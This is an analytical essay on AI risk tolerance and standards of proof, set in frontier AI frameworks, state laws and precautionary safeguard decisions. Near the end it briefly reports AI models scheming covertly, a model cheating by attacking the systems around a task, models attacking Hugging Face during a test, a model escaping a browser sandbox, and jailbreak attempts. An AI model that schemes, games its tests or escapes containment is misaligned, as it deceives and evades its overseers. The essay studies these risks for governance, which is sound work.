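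Koessler and colleagues report that many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year. Suppose a regulator applies the same figure to the risk of an AI disaster. An assessor is 95% sure that the yearly risk is below the limit, but thinks it could be as high as 1 in 100 if she is wrong. By the law of total probability, her average risk could be as high as

0.95 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.05 × 1/100 ≈ 5 in 10,000

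This is about 500 times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance that she is wrong. The next table shows what happens if the regulator changes one of the two numbers and the risk if she is wrong stays at 1 in 100:

| Risk limit per year | Her confidence that the risk is below it | Highest average risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 95% | 1 in 1,996 |
| 1 in a billion | 95% | 1 in 2,000 |
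| 1 in a million | 99% | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | about 1 in 500,000 |

Making the limit 1,000 times stricter lowers the highest possible average risk by only 0.2%, while raising the assessor's confidence from 95% to 99% cuts it to a fifth. A stricter limit protects well when the estimate might be off by a modest factor, but hardly at all when the main worry is that the assessor has overlooked a way for the disaster to happen, because changing the limit doesn't reduce that risk.

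Whether the system meets the original limit depends on which estimate the assessor reports. It fails by a wide margin if she reports her average risk, but may pass easily if she reports the value she thinks most likely. Koessler and colleagues' definition fits either figure.

A regulator could insist on the average. The assessor would then have to estimate her 5% doubt and the 1 in 100, the figures she has least evidence for. A company that wants to release its system would prefer low estimates. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could exploit the subjectivity of risk estimates to get the results they want. They suggest using outside assessors, or dividing a biological attack into steps (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and asking a different assessor about each.

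Dividing the work makes it harder for one person to rig the answer, but the regulator still needs to tell the assessors what kind of estimate to give. Suppose each of the five gives a median, their uncertainties are independent and lognormal, and each 95th percentile is about five times the median (a σ of 1). The product of the five medians is the median of the overall risk, so there is a 50% chance that the true risk is higher. The mean of the overall risk is about 12 times that product (exp(5/2)). Even if every assessor is honest, the company could meet the limit with only 50% confidence.

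### Borrowing limits from other industries

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts AI with industries that state their risk limits as numbers. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which describe what a system can do, not how likely it is to cause harm. Ziosi and colleagues argue that this makes safeguards harder to justify and calibrate.

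The comparison shows what AI lacks in risk tolerance but barely addresses the standard of proof. An AI regulator that copied only the limits would lack practices such as ONR's 95–99% confidence level and its ceiling on claims for software, which stop a nuclear company from relying on an optimistic claim.

A regulator would also have to decide which limit to copy. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people, which range from 1 in a million per year to 1 in 100 billion. Under the strictest limit, an assessor who thinks the risk would be 1 in 100 if she is wrong could accept at most a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, and nobody could honestly claim to be that sure about a new technology.

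### One answer in twenty

AI developers can test limits on benchmark results more easily than limits on disasters. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared five developers' safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta described the risk they would accept mainly in words, while xAI, which makes the Grok models, gave two numbers.

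xAI (2025) set these limits in August of that year as its "risk acceptance criteria" for deployment. The first was that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted" queries about biology and chemistry. The second, which xAI used for the risk of losing control of a model, was a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a benchmark called MASK. MASK compares what a model says when someone asks it a question neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. xAI gave no sample size or confidence level for either limit.

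To see why this matters, imagine that testers put 1,000 restricted queries to a model and it answers 40. That is 4%, which is under the limit. But a model that answers exactly 5% of such queries in the long run would answer 40 or fewer in a test of this size about 8% of the time. The result therefore gives only about 92% statistical confidence that the true rate is below 5%. The number of answers the testers can allow depends on the confidence they need:

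| Required statistical confidence | Most answers allowed in 1,000 queries |
|---|---|
| 50% | 49 |
| 90% | 40 |
| 95% | 38 |
| 99% | 34 |

If xAI simply compared the test result with the limit, a model could pass with 49 answers, which gives about 52% confidence. The testers could easily reach 95% confidence with about 1,350 queries if the model still answered 4% of the time.

These figures assume the queries are independent. If the testers wrote 100 questions and asked each in ten different ways, the model might answer either all ten versions of a question or none. The test would then provide about as much evidence as 100 queries with four answers, which gives only 56% confidence. Salako and Zhao studied this clustering problem in software failures.

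### From a benchmark rate to a risk

Even if everyone knew the true rate was below 5%, they wouldn't know the risk of an attack. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a blog post, points out that xAI didn't specify whether the limit applied to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. People can also reword a request after a refusal. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of working, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting an answer.

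Whether an AI's answer leads to harm depends on whether the answer is correct, whether the person could have found it elsewhere, and whether they have the skill and equipment to use it. The risk also depends on how many people try. At the same answer rate on the benchmark, the yearly risk will be roughly 1,000 times higher if ten groups a year seek a weapon than if one group a century does. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI hadn't tied either of its limits to a specific threat scenario or to specific safeguards.

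The link between MASK and loss of control is even weaker. A model that lied in 49% of the test cases would have passed. xAI used the benchmark on the grounds that deception might make loss of control more likely, but it described the exact scenarios as speculative and hard to specify. Without a scenario, nobody can calculate how much lowering the dishonesty rate from 49% to 20% would reduce the risk.

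Outsiders also had difficulty telling whether xAI followed its own limits. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company didn't report whether it had met the 1 in 20 limit. When xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, it said the MASK results raised no serious concerns because people were unlikely to use the model as a general assistant. The post objects that the limit made no exception for coding models.

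xAI (2025) kept both numbers when it revised the framework in December. By the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, they were gone. xAI (2026) now promises to apply acceptance criteria with a "margin of security" and to make "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including how reliable the tests were. The new framework pays more attention to the quality of the evidence than the old one did. But it has no number for either parameter, so an outsider can't tell how much risk xAI accepts or how sure it needs to be.

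xAI also says that it will judge four main kinds of risk separately and then judge the overall risk. The four are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. If it were 95% sure that each was within its limit, and the doubts were independent, it would be only 81% sure that all four were. A company that wanted 95% confidence in the whole set would need almost 99% confidence in each.

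### Can a safety margin do the same job?

xAI took some of its new terminology from the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* sets out, companies that sign the chapter commit to specifying acceptance criteria for "systemic" risks, and to deciding on that basis whether to develop or release a model. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, each company chooses its own level of acceptable risk but has to define it in advance.

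The Code also requires a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues explain that this must allow for three kinds of problem:

1. The source of the risk may change, for instance because a model becomes more capable after the assessment.
2. The assessment may be flawed, for instance because testers failed to bring out everything the model can do.
3. The safeguards may not work, for instance because users find a way around them.

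All three are good reasons for caution. The second concerns the strength of the evidence, so the margin partly substitutes for a required confidence. How fully it does so depends on how wrong the estimate might be.

For example, suppose a company sets a limit of one in a million per year and a tenfold margin, so it releases a model only if its median estimate is at most one in 10 million. If its uncertainty is lognormal and the estimate is exactly one in 10 million, the margin has these effects:

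| How far the 95th percentile is above the estimate | Confidence that the risk is within the limit | Average risk compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 99.97% | about an eighth |
| 10 times | 95% | about a quarter |
| 30 times | 87% | about 85% |
| 100 times | 79% | 5 times |

The same margin can therefore make it nearly certain that the risk is under the limit, or leave a one-in-five chance that it is over. Companies are most likely to be in the last row when they assess a new kind of danger, which is when they most need the margin to work. To choose a sensible margin, a company has to know how uncertain its estimate is and decide how much doubt to accept, which means setting a required confidence.

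The same problem arises when the limit is a test score. Suppose a company will add safeguards if a model can complete 50% of a set of dangerous tasks, and the model completes 30%. The testers think that better prompting could add 10 percentage points and that later updates could add another 10, so the company allows a margin of 20 points. With this same margin, the model has a good chance of crossing the threshold if those figures are best guesses, but is unlikely to cross it if the testers are 95% sure that neither gain will be larger.

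Many risk estimates won't be numerical. Ziosi and colleagues report that the Code accepts estimates such as "moderate", or "unlikely" combined with a "high" impact. A company can't divide "moderate" by ten, so it would have to build in the margin some other way, such as adopting the safeguards meant for the next tier up. That would resemble the one-level downgrade that Bloomfield and colleagues suspected was sometimes too small.

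A margin can also hide how cautious a company is. A limit of one in a million with a tenfold margin leads to the same decisions as a limit of one in 10 million with no margin. Because the company chooses both, it can widen the margin and relax the limit by the same factor without changing its decisions. Ziosi and colleagues also find that developers often leave the margin out.

According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the Code's Measure 4.1, companies have to provide measurable thresholds for each systemic risk, an explanation of how the thresholds guide decisions, a justification of why the approach ensures safety, and the margin. The summary does not list a required level of confidence. The Code does set a demanding standard of proof for the choice of method, which is a separate question from whether a risk is acceptable. Under the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), companies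 will often have to use state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can show that systemic risk is "conclusively ruled out".

A company could fill this gap under the current Code. In its justification, it could state that the margin is large enough to make it, for example, 95% confident that the true risk is within the limit, and explain where that figure came from. Regulators could then check whether the margin matched the claim.

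### What a limit can do before anyone can verify it

A defender of numerical limits can reply that it is too early to ask for confidence levels. Nobody can yet estimate these risks well, and a limit may be useful long before anyone can show that a system meets it.

Publishing a limit makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues make this argument, and CSET describes the Code's advance criteria in the same way. Limits also let a company compare different dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths. If it tolerates 100 times more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons, someone will at least notice and ask why.

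An assessor can also work backwards from a limit to the evidence she needs, as Ord and colleagues did from an acceptable number of deaths for the Large Hadron Collider. If she accepts a limit of one in a million on the average risk and thinks there is a 5% chance that her argument is wrong, then the risk in that case must be below about 1 in 50,000. If she can't defend that figure, she knows she should work on reducing her doubt about the argument.

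The reply is right about all of this, but xAI's experience shows how easily a published limit can fail to constrain a company. Its two numerical limits were in force for less than a year. In that time, critics had no report on one of them and saw the company explain away a result on the other. A published limit restrains a company only if outsiders can see the results and the company has to account for any change to the limit.

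The case for using risk limits to set capability thresholds is stronger, because an approximate answer is still better than a threshold chosen without considering how likely harm is. Koessler and colleagues suggest that companies set a risk limit, model how a system's capabilities could lead to harm, and then work out the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit.

For example, a company might accept an extra chance of 1 in 10,000 per year that someone builds a biological weapon with its model's help. If its analysts expect ten groups a year to try, the model must raise each group's chance of success by no more than about 1 in 100,000 to stay within that limit. The company would require extra safeguards for any model that could raise it by more.

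But if the analysts think there is a 10% chance that 100 groups will try, they have to choose whether to plan for ten or 100. Planning for ten leaves a 10% chance that the threshold is too lenient, while planning for 100 makes it ten times stricter. Their choice implicitly sets a required confidence for the threshold. If they publish the number of groups they planned for and how sure they are of it, other people can challenge the choice.

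## What goes wrong when an AI proposal demands assurance but sets no risk limit?

Safety cases for AI often have the opposite gap. They are meant to show convincingly that a system is safe enough, but many never specify what level of risk counts as safe enough.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a template for arguing that an AI model can't help much with cyberattacks. The template's top-level claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". A reader can't tell whether that allows a 1 in 100 chance of a billion-dollar attack or only a 1 in a million chance.

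Barrett and colleagues separate the probability stated in a claim, such as "the chance of more than $1 billion of damage is no more than 1%", from confidence in the argument for it. A developer can trade one against the other, for instance by claiming that the model poses no cyber risk at all and accepting lower confidence in the argument.

They explain the difference with a weather forecast. If a forecaster's predictions of sun are wrong one time in 20, she should be 95% confident in the next one. Her 5% doubt is also the chance that it won't be sunny, because "it will be sunny" is a claim about what will happen. By contrast, if a claim that a risk is below some limit is false, the risk is higher than the limit, but the disaster may still never happen.

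Suppose three developers each announce that they are 95% sure their model is safe, and each means something different by "safe":

| What "safe" means | Yearly chance of disaster if the claim is false | Highest overall chance of disaster in a year |
|---|---|---|
| The yearly chance of disaster is below 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 20,000 |
| The yearly chance of disaster is below 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | about 1 in 69 |
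| No disaster will happen this year | Certain | 1 in 20 |

The highest chance in the table is nearly 1,000 times the lowest, although all three developers report the same confidence. For the third developer, being 95% sure that the model is safe means accepting a 5% chance of disaster. If ten developers each released a model on those terms, and the dangers were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be 40%.

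A developer can also become more confident without learning anything, by loosening its definition of "unacceptable" risk. Suppose an assessor is 60% sure that the yearly chance of disaster is below 1 in 10,000 and 99% sure that it is below 1 in 100. If nobody has set a limit, she can honestly report either 60% or 99% confidence that the risk is acceptable.

### Seven parts at 99.3%

High confidence is hard to reach even for a precise claim. Barrett and colleagues take one fragment of the cyber argument, which claims that a company could detect a new kind of attack and take its model offline within seven days. Three things have to be true:

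1. Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day.
2. The company updates its safety case within five days of that.
3. It takes the model offline within one more day.

Each claim needs evidence and an assumption that the evidence is relevant, for instance that an emergency drill resembles a real emergency. A further assumption, that the three steps follow one another without delay, brings the total to seven parts.

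If the seven parts are independent and each is true with probability *p*, the whole fragment holds with probability *p*⁷, which reaches 95% only if *p* is at least about 99.3%. A more cautious method adds up the doubts about each part, which works even if the parts are not independent. Splitting the allowed 5% doubt equally among the seven parts leaves about 0.7% for each, so each must again be at least about 99.3% likely to be true.

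Barrett and colleagues expect that level to be extremely difficult to reach for any of the seven. In the emergency drill, for example, they note that staff under pressure might not follow the procedure they had practised. A full safety case also has many more parts, and with 70 of them, each would need about 99.93%.

These methods penalise thoroughness, because every extra uncertain claim lowers the total. A developer who states ten assumptions will therefore get a lower score than one who makes the same assumptions without stating them. Barrett and colleagues point out that supporting a claim with several different arguments might improve the result. For example, if two independent arguments are each 80% likely to be sound, there is a 96% chance that at least one is.

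A developer that reached 95% confidence in the seven-day claim still wouldn't know whether the risk was acceptable, because an attack could do a lot of damage in a week. The example covers this in another branch of the argument, where the premise is that no new kind of attack has ever caused more than $1 billion in losses in the seven days after its detection, and the conclusion is that an AI-assisted one won't either.

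This introduces a limit of $1 billion that the top-level claim doesn't mention. Barrett and colleagues invented the details as an illustration, and they note that this part of the argument considers only monetary harm. In a real safety case, whoever chose such a figure would set much of the risk tolerance in a place where few readers would look for it.

### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

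A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, used similar wording. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Under the June version, a developer would have needed a safety plan giving "reasonable assurance" that its models would not pose an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

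The bill set no number for its standard of proof, "reasonable assurance", or its risk tolerance, "unreasonable risk". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wanted the bill's author to remove or change its provisions for enforcement before any harm occurred, citing as an example the duty to run tests that provided "reasonable assurance".

In August, Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, explains that models can behave in unexpected ways and that nobody can foresee every harm. It adds that "reasonable care", meaning the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation, is the most common standard in existing liability law.

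The new wording concerns a developer's conduct instead of the strength of its evidence. Suppose a developer tests a model as thoroughly as any reasonable company would, and ends up only 70% sure that the risk isn't unreasonable. Few people would call that reasonable assurance, even though the developer has taken reasonable care.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed by both houses, still banned developers from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Its opening definitions cover "critical harm", "model weight" and "person", but not "unreasonable risk".

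The bill listed four considerations for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its safety plan, how faithfully it followed the plan, how the plan compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it investigated and managed the risks. A court could have examined all four and still not known whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of mass casualties was too high.

Courts could have drawn on American negligence law, which has long dealt with unreasonable risks. Under a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a person is negligent if they omit a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. For example, a $10 million safeguard that lowers the chance of a $500 million disaster by 5 percentage points prevents $25 million of expected harm, so a developer should adopt it. If it lowers the chance by only 1 percentage point, it prevents $5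 million, and the developer can leave it out. The test identifies which precautions are worth taking, but it doesn't set the maximum risk that a ban on release would need for a model whose developer has already taken them all.

One provision of the bill would have required developers to give the Attorney General a yearly assessment of the risk that their safety plan would be insufficient even if they complied with it. But the bill set no level at which this risk would prevent a release.

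The missing standard of proof could also have affected which side lost when the evidence was weak. The Attorney General would have enforced the bill through civil lawsuits, where the plaintiff normally has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. If the evidence suggested a 30% chance that a model's risk was unreasonable, the state would probably have failed to prove a breach of the release ban. A developer required to provide reasonable assurance would have had trouble with the same evidence, because it could be only 70% sure that its model's risk was acceptable.

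A state body might eventually have explained what "unreasonable" meant. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version of the bill would have created a Frontier Model Division to issue standards "sufficient to prevent unreasonable risks". The August amendments removed the division and assigned safety guidance to an existing agency. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the bill, so neither the agency nor the courts had to interpret "unreasonable".

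### What the state laws settle

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called "much narrower than its predecessor" because it relies on transparency. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The law uses these figures to define how severe the harm must be, but describes how likely it must be only as "foreseeable and material".

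AI developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. Each company therefore chooses its own thresholds. None of these duties includes a maximum probability of catastrophe or a minimum level of confidence.

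Companies have to comply with whatever they publish, which gives them a reason to avoid numbers. An outsider could check a company's records against a promise to release a model only when the company was 95% confident that the yearly chance of catastrophe was below 1 in 10,000. A breach would be much harder to prove if the company had promised only to keep risks "acceptable". The company could also change its framework, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

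New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. It prohibited large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and required a yearly outside audit, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Lawmakers later removed both the audit requirement and the prohibition, whose risk limit was undefined. The amended act uses SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and requires identical safety frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

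Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, closely follows the other two laws but brings back a mandatory independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the requirement as a yearly compliance audit starting in 2028.

| | Harm covered | Limit on how likely it may be | Required strength of evidence | Outside audit |
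|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as passed (vetoed) | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage | No "unreasonable risk" | None stated; developers must take "reasonable care" | Yearly |
| SB 53 (California) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage | None; companies set capability thresholds | None stated | Not required |
| RAISE Act as amended (New York) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | None stated | Not required |
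| SB 315 (Illinois) | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 | None stated | Yearly, from 2028 |

A compliance audit can make the public more confident that a company kept its promises, but not necessarily that its model is safe. Suppose one company promises to keep the yearly chance of catastrophe below 1 in a million, and another promises that its executives will discuss the risks before each release. Both could pass their audits, but the second would pass more easily because the auditor would only need to check that the meetings took place.

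### Waiting for scientists to agree

The Statement on Superintelligence, a short public appeal that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, makes a much stronger demand. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

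The Statement settles the burden of proof and the default outcome, because development stays banned until supporters of development have persuaded others. But its standard of proof is a level of agreement among scientists, and the Statement sets no level of risk for them to agree on.

Suppose 100 scientists agree on the evidence and all think that superintelligence has a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone. If half of them would accept that risk and half wouldn't, they have no consensus that development is safe, and more research won't produce one. In another group of 100, 95 scientists might agree that development is safe, although some mean that the chance of disaster is below 1 in 10 and others mean that it is below 1 in a million.

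Agreement also differs from confidence. Ninety-five scientists can agree that something is probably safe when each is only 60% sure. If they all rely on an assumption with a 10% chance of being wrong, their argument has at least a 10% chance of failing, however many of them endorse it. The safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider had a shared flaw of this kind.

The public could set the missing risk tolerance, since the Statement also demands public buy-in. Scientists would estimate the chance of catastrophe, and the public would decide whether it was low enough. But the Statement asks scientists to agree that development will be done "safely", so they would have to decide for themselves what chance is low enough. A more precise version would ask for a scientific consensus that the chance of catastrophe is below a limit the public has accepted.

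Leaving out a numerical risk limit makes sense in an appeal meant to attract many signatures, because people who would choose different limits can all sign it. But a government that turned the appeal into law would have to choose a limit or decide who should.

### The case for leaving the words vague

Defenders of qualitative terms can argue that numbers would create false precision, and Barrett and colleagues' work gives this argument some support. Barrett and colleagues assigned illustrative confidence levels of 60%, 90% and 80% to the evidence for the three steps of the seven-day response. After they added doubts about the assumptions, the overall confidence was 20% by one method and zero by the other. They also cite interviews with 19 safety-case practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical confidence negatively and only one positively. They suggest using language models as a panel of experts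 so that other people can reproduce the estimates, but a reproducible estimate can still be wrong.

This is a good argument against requiring a precise confidence figure, but a weaker one against a numerical risk limit. A confidence figure is an estimate and may be mistaken, whereas a regulator who sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 is choosing how much risk to accept.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, defend flexibility for a different reason. They think AI researchers have borrowed the idea of a safety case without many of the methods engineers use with it. For instance, engineers build a safety case from the start of development, while AI researchers mostly write about the decision to release a finished model. They also object to a proposal to turn safety arguments into "hard standards", arguing that safety cases belong to a style of regulation that sets goals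 and lets each company show how its own system meets them.

But even in this flexible approach, somebody has to choose a risk tolerance. Feakins and colleagues describe setting an acceptable level of risk as a normal part of safety engineering, and write that regulators, users and developers "need to decide" how much remaining risk to tolerate. The company can choose how to show that it has met the goal.

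One of Feakins and colleagues' own examples shows how easily people can skip setting a risk limit. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, reported that a training method reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A model schemes when it covertly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the developer may accept the remaining risk. But a model that schemed in 0.9% of a million similar situations would do so 9,000 times, and without a limit nobody can tell whether that is acceptable.

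They also present a sample safety case with the top-level goal that an AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". Like the weather forecast, this is a claim about what will happen. Someone who is 95% confident in it is accepting a 5% chance of catastrophe.

For risks that developers can't eliminate, Feakins and colleagues recommend ALARP, the British principle of reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable. They note that even a negligible chance of human extinction might count as an infinite risk because the harm is so large. They think ALARP eases this problem, since a company can stop once further safeguards would cost grossly more than they are worth. But if the harm were infinite, no safeguard would cost too much, and the company could never stop. A company can use ALARP to decide when to stop only after someone has put a finite value on the harm or chosen a probability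 low enough to accept, as British nuclear regulators do.

Qualitative terms also have the advantage of adapting as technology changes. SB 1047 would have compared developers with one another, so a safety plan that was good enough one year might have looked inferior the next. But the standard could also have weakened if competition had led every developer to test less.

Vague terms can also become clearer as people apply them. After the benzene ruling, for example, OSHA had to work out what counted as a "significant" risk. AI law offers fewer opportunities for this. SB 1047 reserved its main civil penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, so the first court ruling on penalties might have come only after a disaster. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act don't ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk, so courts that apply them won't need to decide which risks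 are unreasonable. Feakins and colleagues add that companies in other industries can work from established standards and regulations, which frontier AI doesn't yet have.

A regulator could keep much of the flexibility by putting a number on the limit and describing the standard of proof in words. In the sample safety case, the goal might then be to show that the system has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to more than 50 deaths. The company would still choose its own evidence, and outside reviewers would look for flaws in the argument, as Barrett and colleagues recommend. Inspectors might still disagree about whether the evidence was convincing, but they would be judging the same claim.

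## What do AI developers fix when they say they cannot rule out a danger?

AI developers have several times added safeguards to a model before anyone could show that it was dangerous. They explained that they could not rule out some capability, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has crossed a developer's capability threshold for extra safeguards. If the developer's rule is to add the safeguards unless it has ruled the capability out, it adds them. If the rule is to add them only once tests have shown the capability, it waits. Both rules use the same capability threshold but different standards of proof.

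Companies set different standards of proof for requiring safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes a rule that requires stronger safeguards if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company hasn't determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" it. Amazon promises safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of 12 companies' policies by a non-profit that tests AI models.

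"Ruled out" has to mean that the chance of the danger is below some cutoff, because if it meant that the chance was zero, every model would need the safeguards. The assessor's estimate of 20% triggers the safeguards at a cutoff of 5% but not at 25%.

The earlier formula for the required confidence also gives a sensible cutoff. It depends on how much worse it is to leave out safeguards that a model needs than to add ones that it doesn't:

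| Cost of leaving out needed safeguards, compared with adding unneeded ones | Add safeguards if the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above |
|---|---|
| 99 times as high | 1% |
| 19 times as high | 5% |
| 4 times as high | 20% |
| The same | 50% |
| One-nineteenth as high | 95% |

A developer that waits until it is 95% sure of a danger before adding safeguards is acting as if having unneeded safeguards were 19 times as bad as lacking needed ones. That would be a strange view of biological weapons, unless the safeguards were extremely expensive.

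### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The threshold for ASL-3 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's previous model was far enough below this threshold not to need ASL-3. Opus 4 did clearly better on some related tests, and some outside testers said it performed differently from any model they had tested.

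Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 because it "could not rule out the need" for them, though it had not determined that they were necessary. It kept studying whether the model needed them and said it might remove them if it did not. Anthropic did rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4. But it published no probability for either judgement, so an outsider can't tell how unlikely a danger had to be before Anthropic considered it ruled out.

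A low cutoff made sense here because the safeguards imposed a fairly small burden. They included programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. Anthropic expected these programs to require moderately more computing and to block some harmless requests by mistake. The company also wanted to practise running the safeguards before it needed them, so even launching them unnecessarily would have had some value.

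OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which means the system could significantly help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT agent system card* acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" of this and calls the decision precautionary. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, said publicly that he couldn't "say for sure" that the system was capable of this, but that releasing it without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). The *GPT-5* system card repeats the precautionary rating for a later model.

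"No definitive evidence" reveals even less about the standard of proof than "cannot rule out" does. An assessor could use the phrase whether she thought the chance that the system had the capability was 5% or 90%. The phrase shows that OpenAI didn't wait for proof, but not how much evidence it required.

### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra in 2026 shows the same threshold at two levels of confidence. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and write working attacks on them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

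On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra. While the question was open, it introduced stricter security controls, monitored every use of Astra as an agent, and paused any internal work with the model that didn't yet meet the new requirements (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 18 August the company described its evidence as "preliminary" (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

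By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to conclude that Astra met the threshold. The model had scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that, in tests led by experts, the model broke out of a web browser's protections and took full control of a well-defended operating system. No model had reached the Critical level before, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

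If OpenAI had waited for this conclusion, the precautions it announced on 7 August would have started about three and a half weeks later. OpenAI had also taken a precaution that summer that was not due to the trigger, pausing some training for two weeks after other OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

Once OpenAI was convinced of the capability, it still had to decide whether to release the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm, and for a Critical model it requires them during development too. OpenAI wrote that it believed Astra's safeguards met this requirement for release, but it didn't state how much risk would remain or how sure it was.

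This second decision needs its own standard of proof. If OpenAI were as cautious about Astra's safeguards as it had been about the model's capability, it would release Astra only after ruling out that the safeguards were inadequate. "We believe" suggests a lower standard, although OpenAI may have been much surer than the phrase implies.

The test results OpenAI published don't settle how sure it should have been. In one set of tests, people or programs tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards might have stopped some of the requests Astra didn't refuse. In another test, the models could cheat by attacking the systems around a task instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of cases and Astra never did. By the formula for failure-free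 tests, if Astra didn't cheat in any of 50 cases, we could be 95% confident only that it cheats less than about 6% of the time in such tests. With 500 cases, that upper limit would fall to 0.6%.

### From capability to harm

A model that could help someone build a weapon won't necessarily cause an attack. Anthropic's experts described the work as difficult and prone to failure, often with steps that are especially hard to get past. Anthropic was also unsure how long someone would need access to a model to benefit from it, how many people might try, and how complicated the path to a weapon would be.

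These doubts can matter much more than doubt about the capability. Let *q* be the chance that a model has crossed the threshold and *h* the yearly chance of a disaster if it has. Ignoring any risk from a model below the threshold, the average risk is *q* × *h*:

| Yearly chance of disaster if the model has crossed the threshold | Average risk if *q* is 20% | Average risk if *q* is 95% |
|---|---|---|
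| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500,000 | about 1 in 105,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | about 1 in 1,050 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 | about 1 in 105 |

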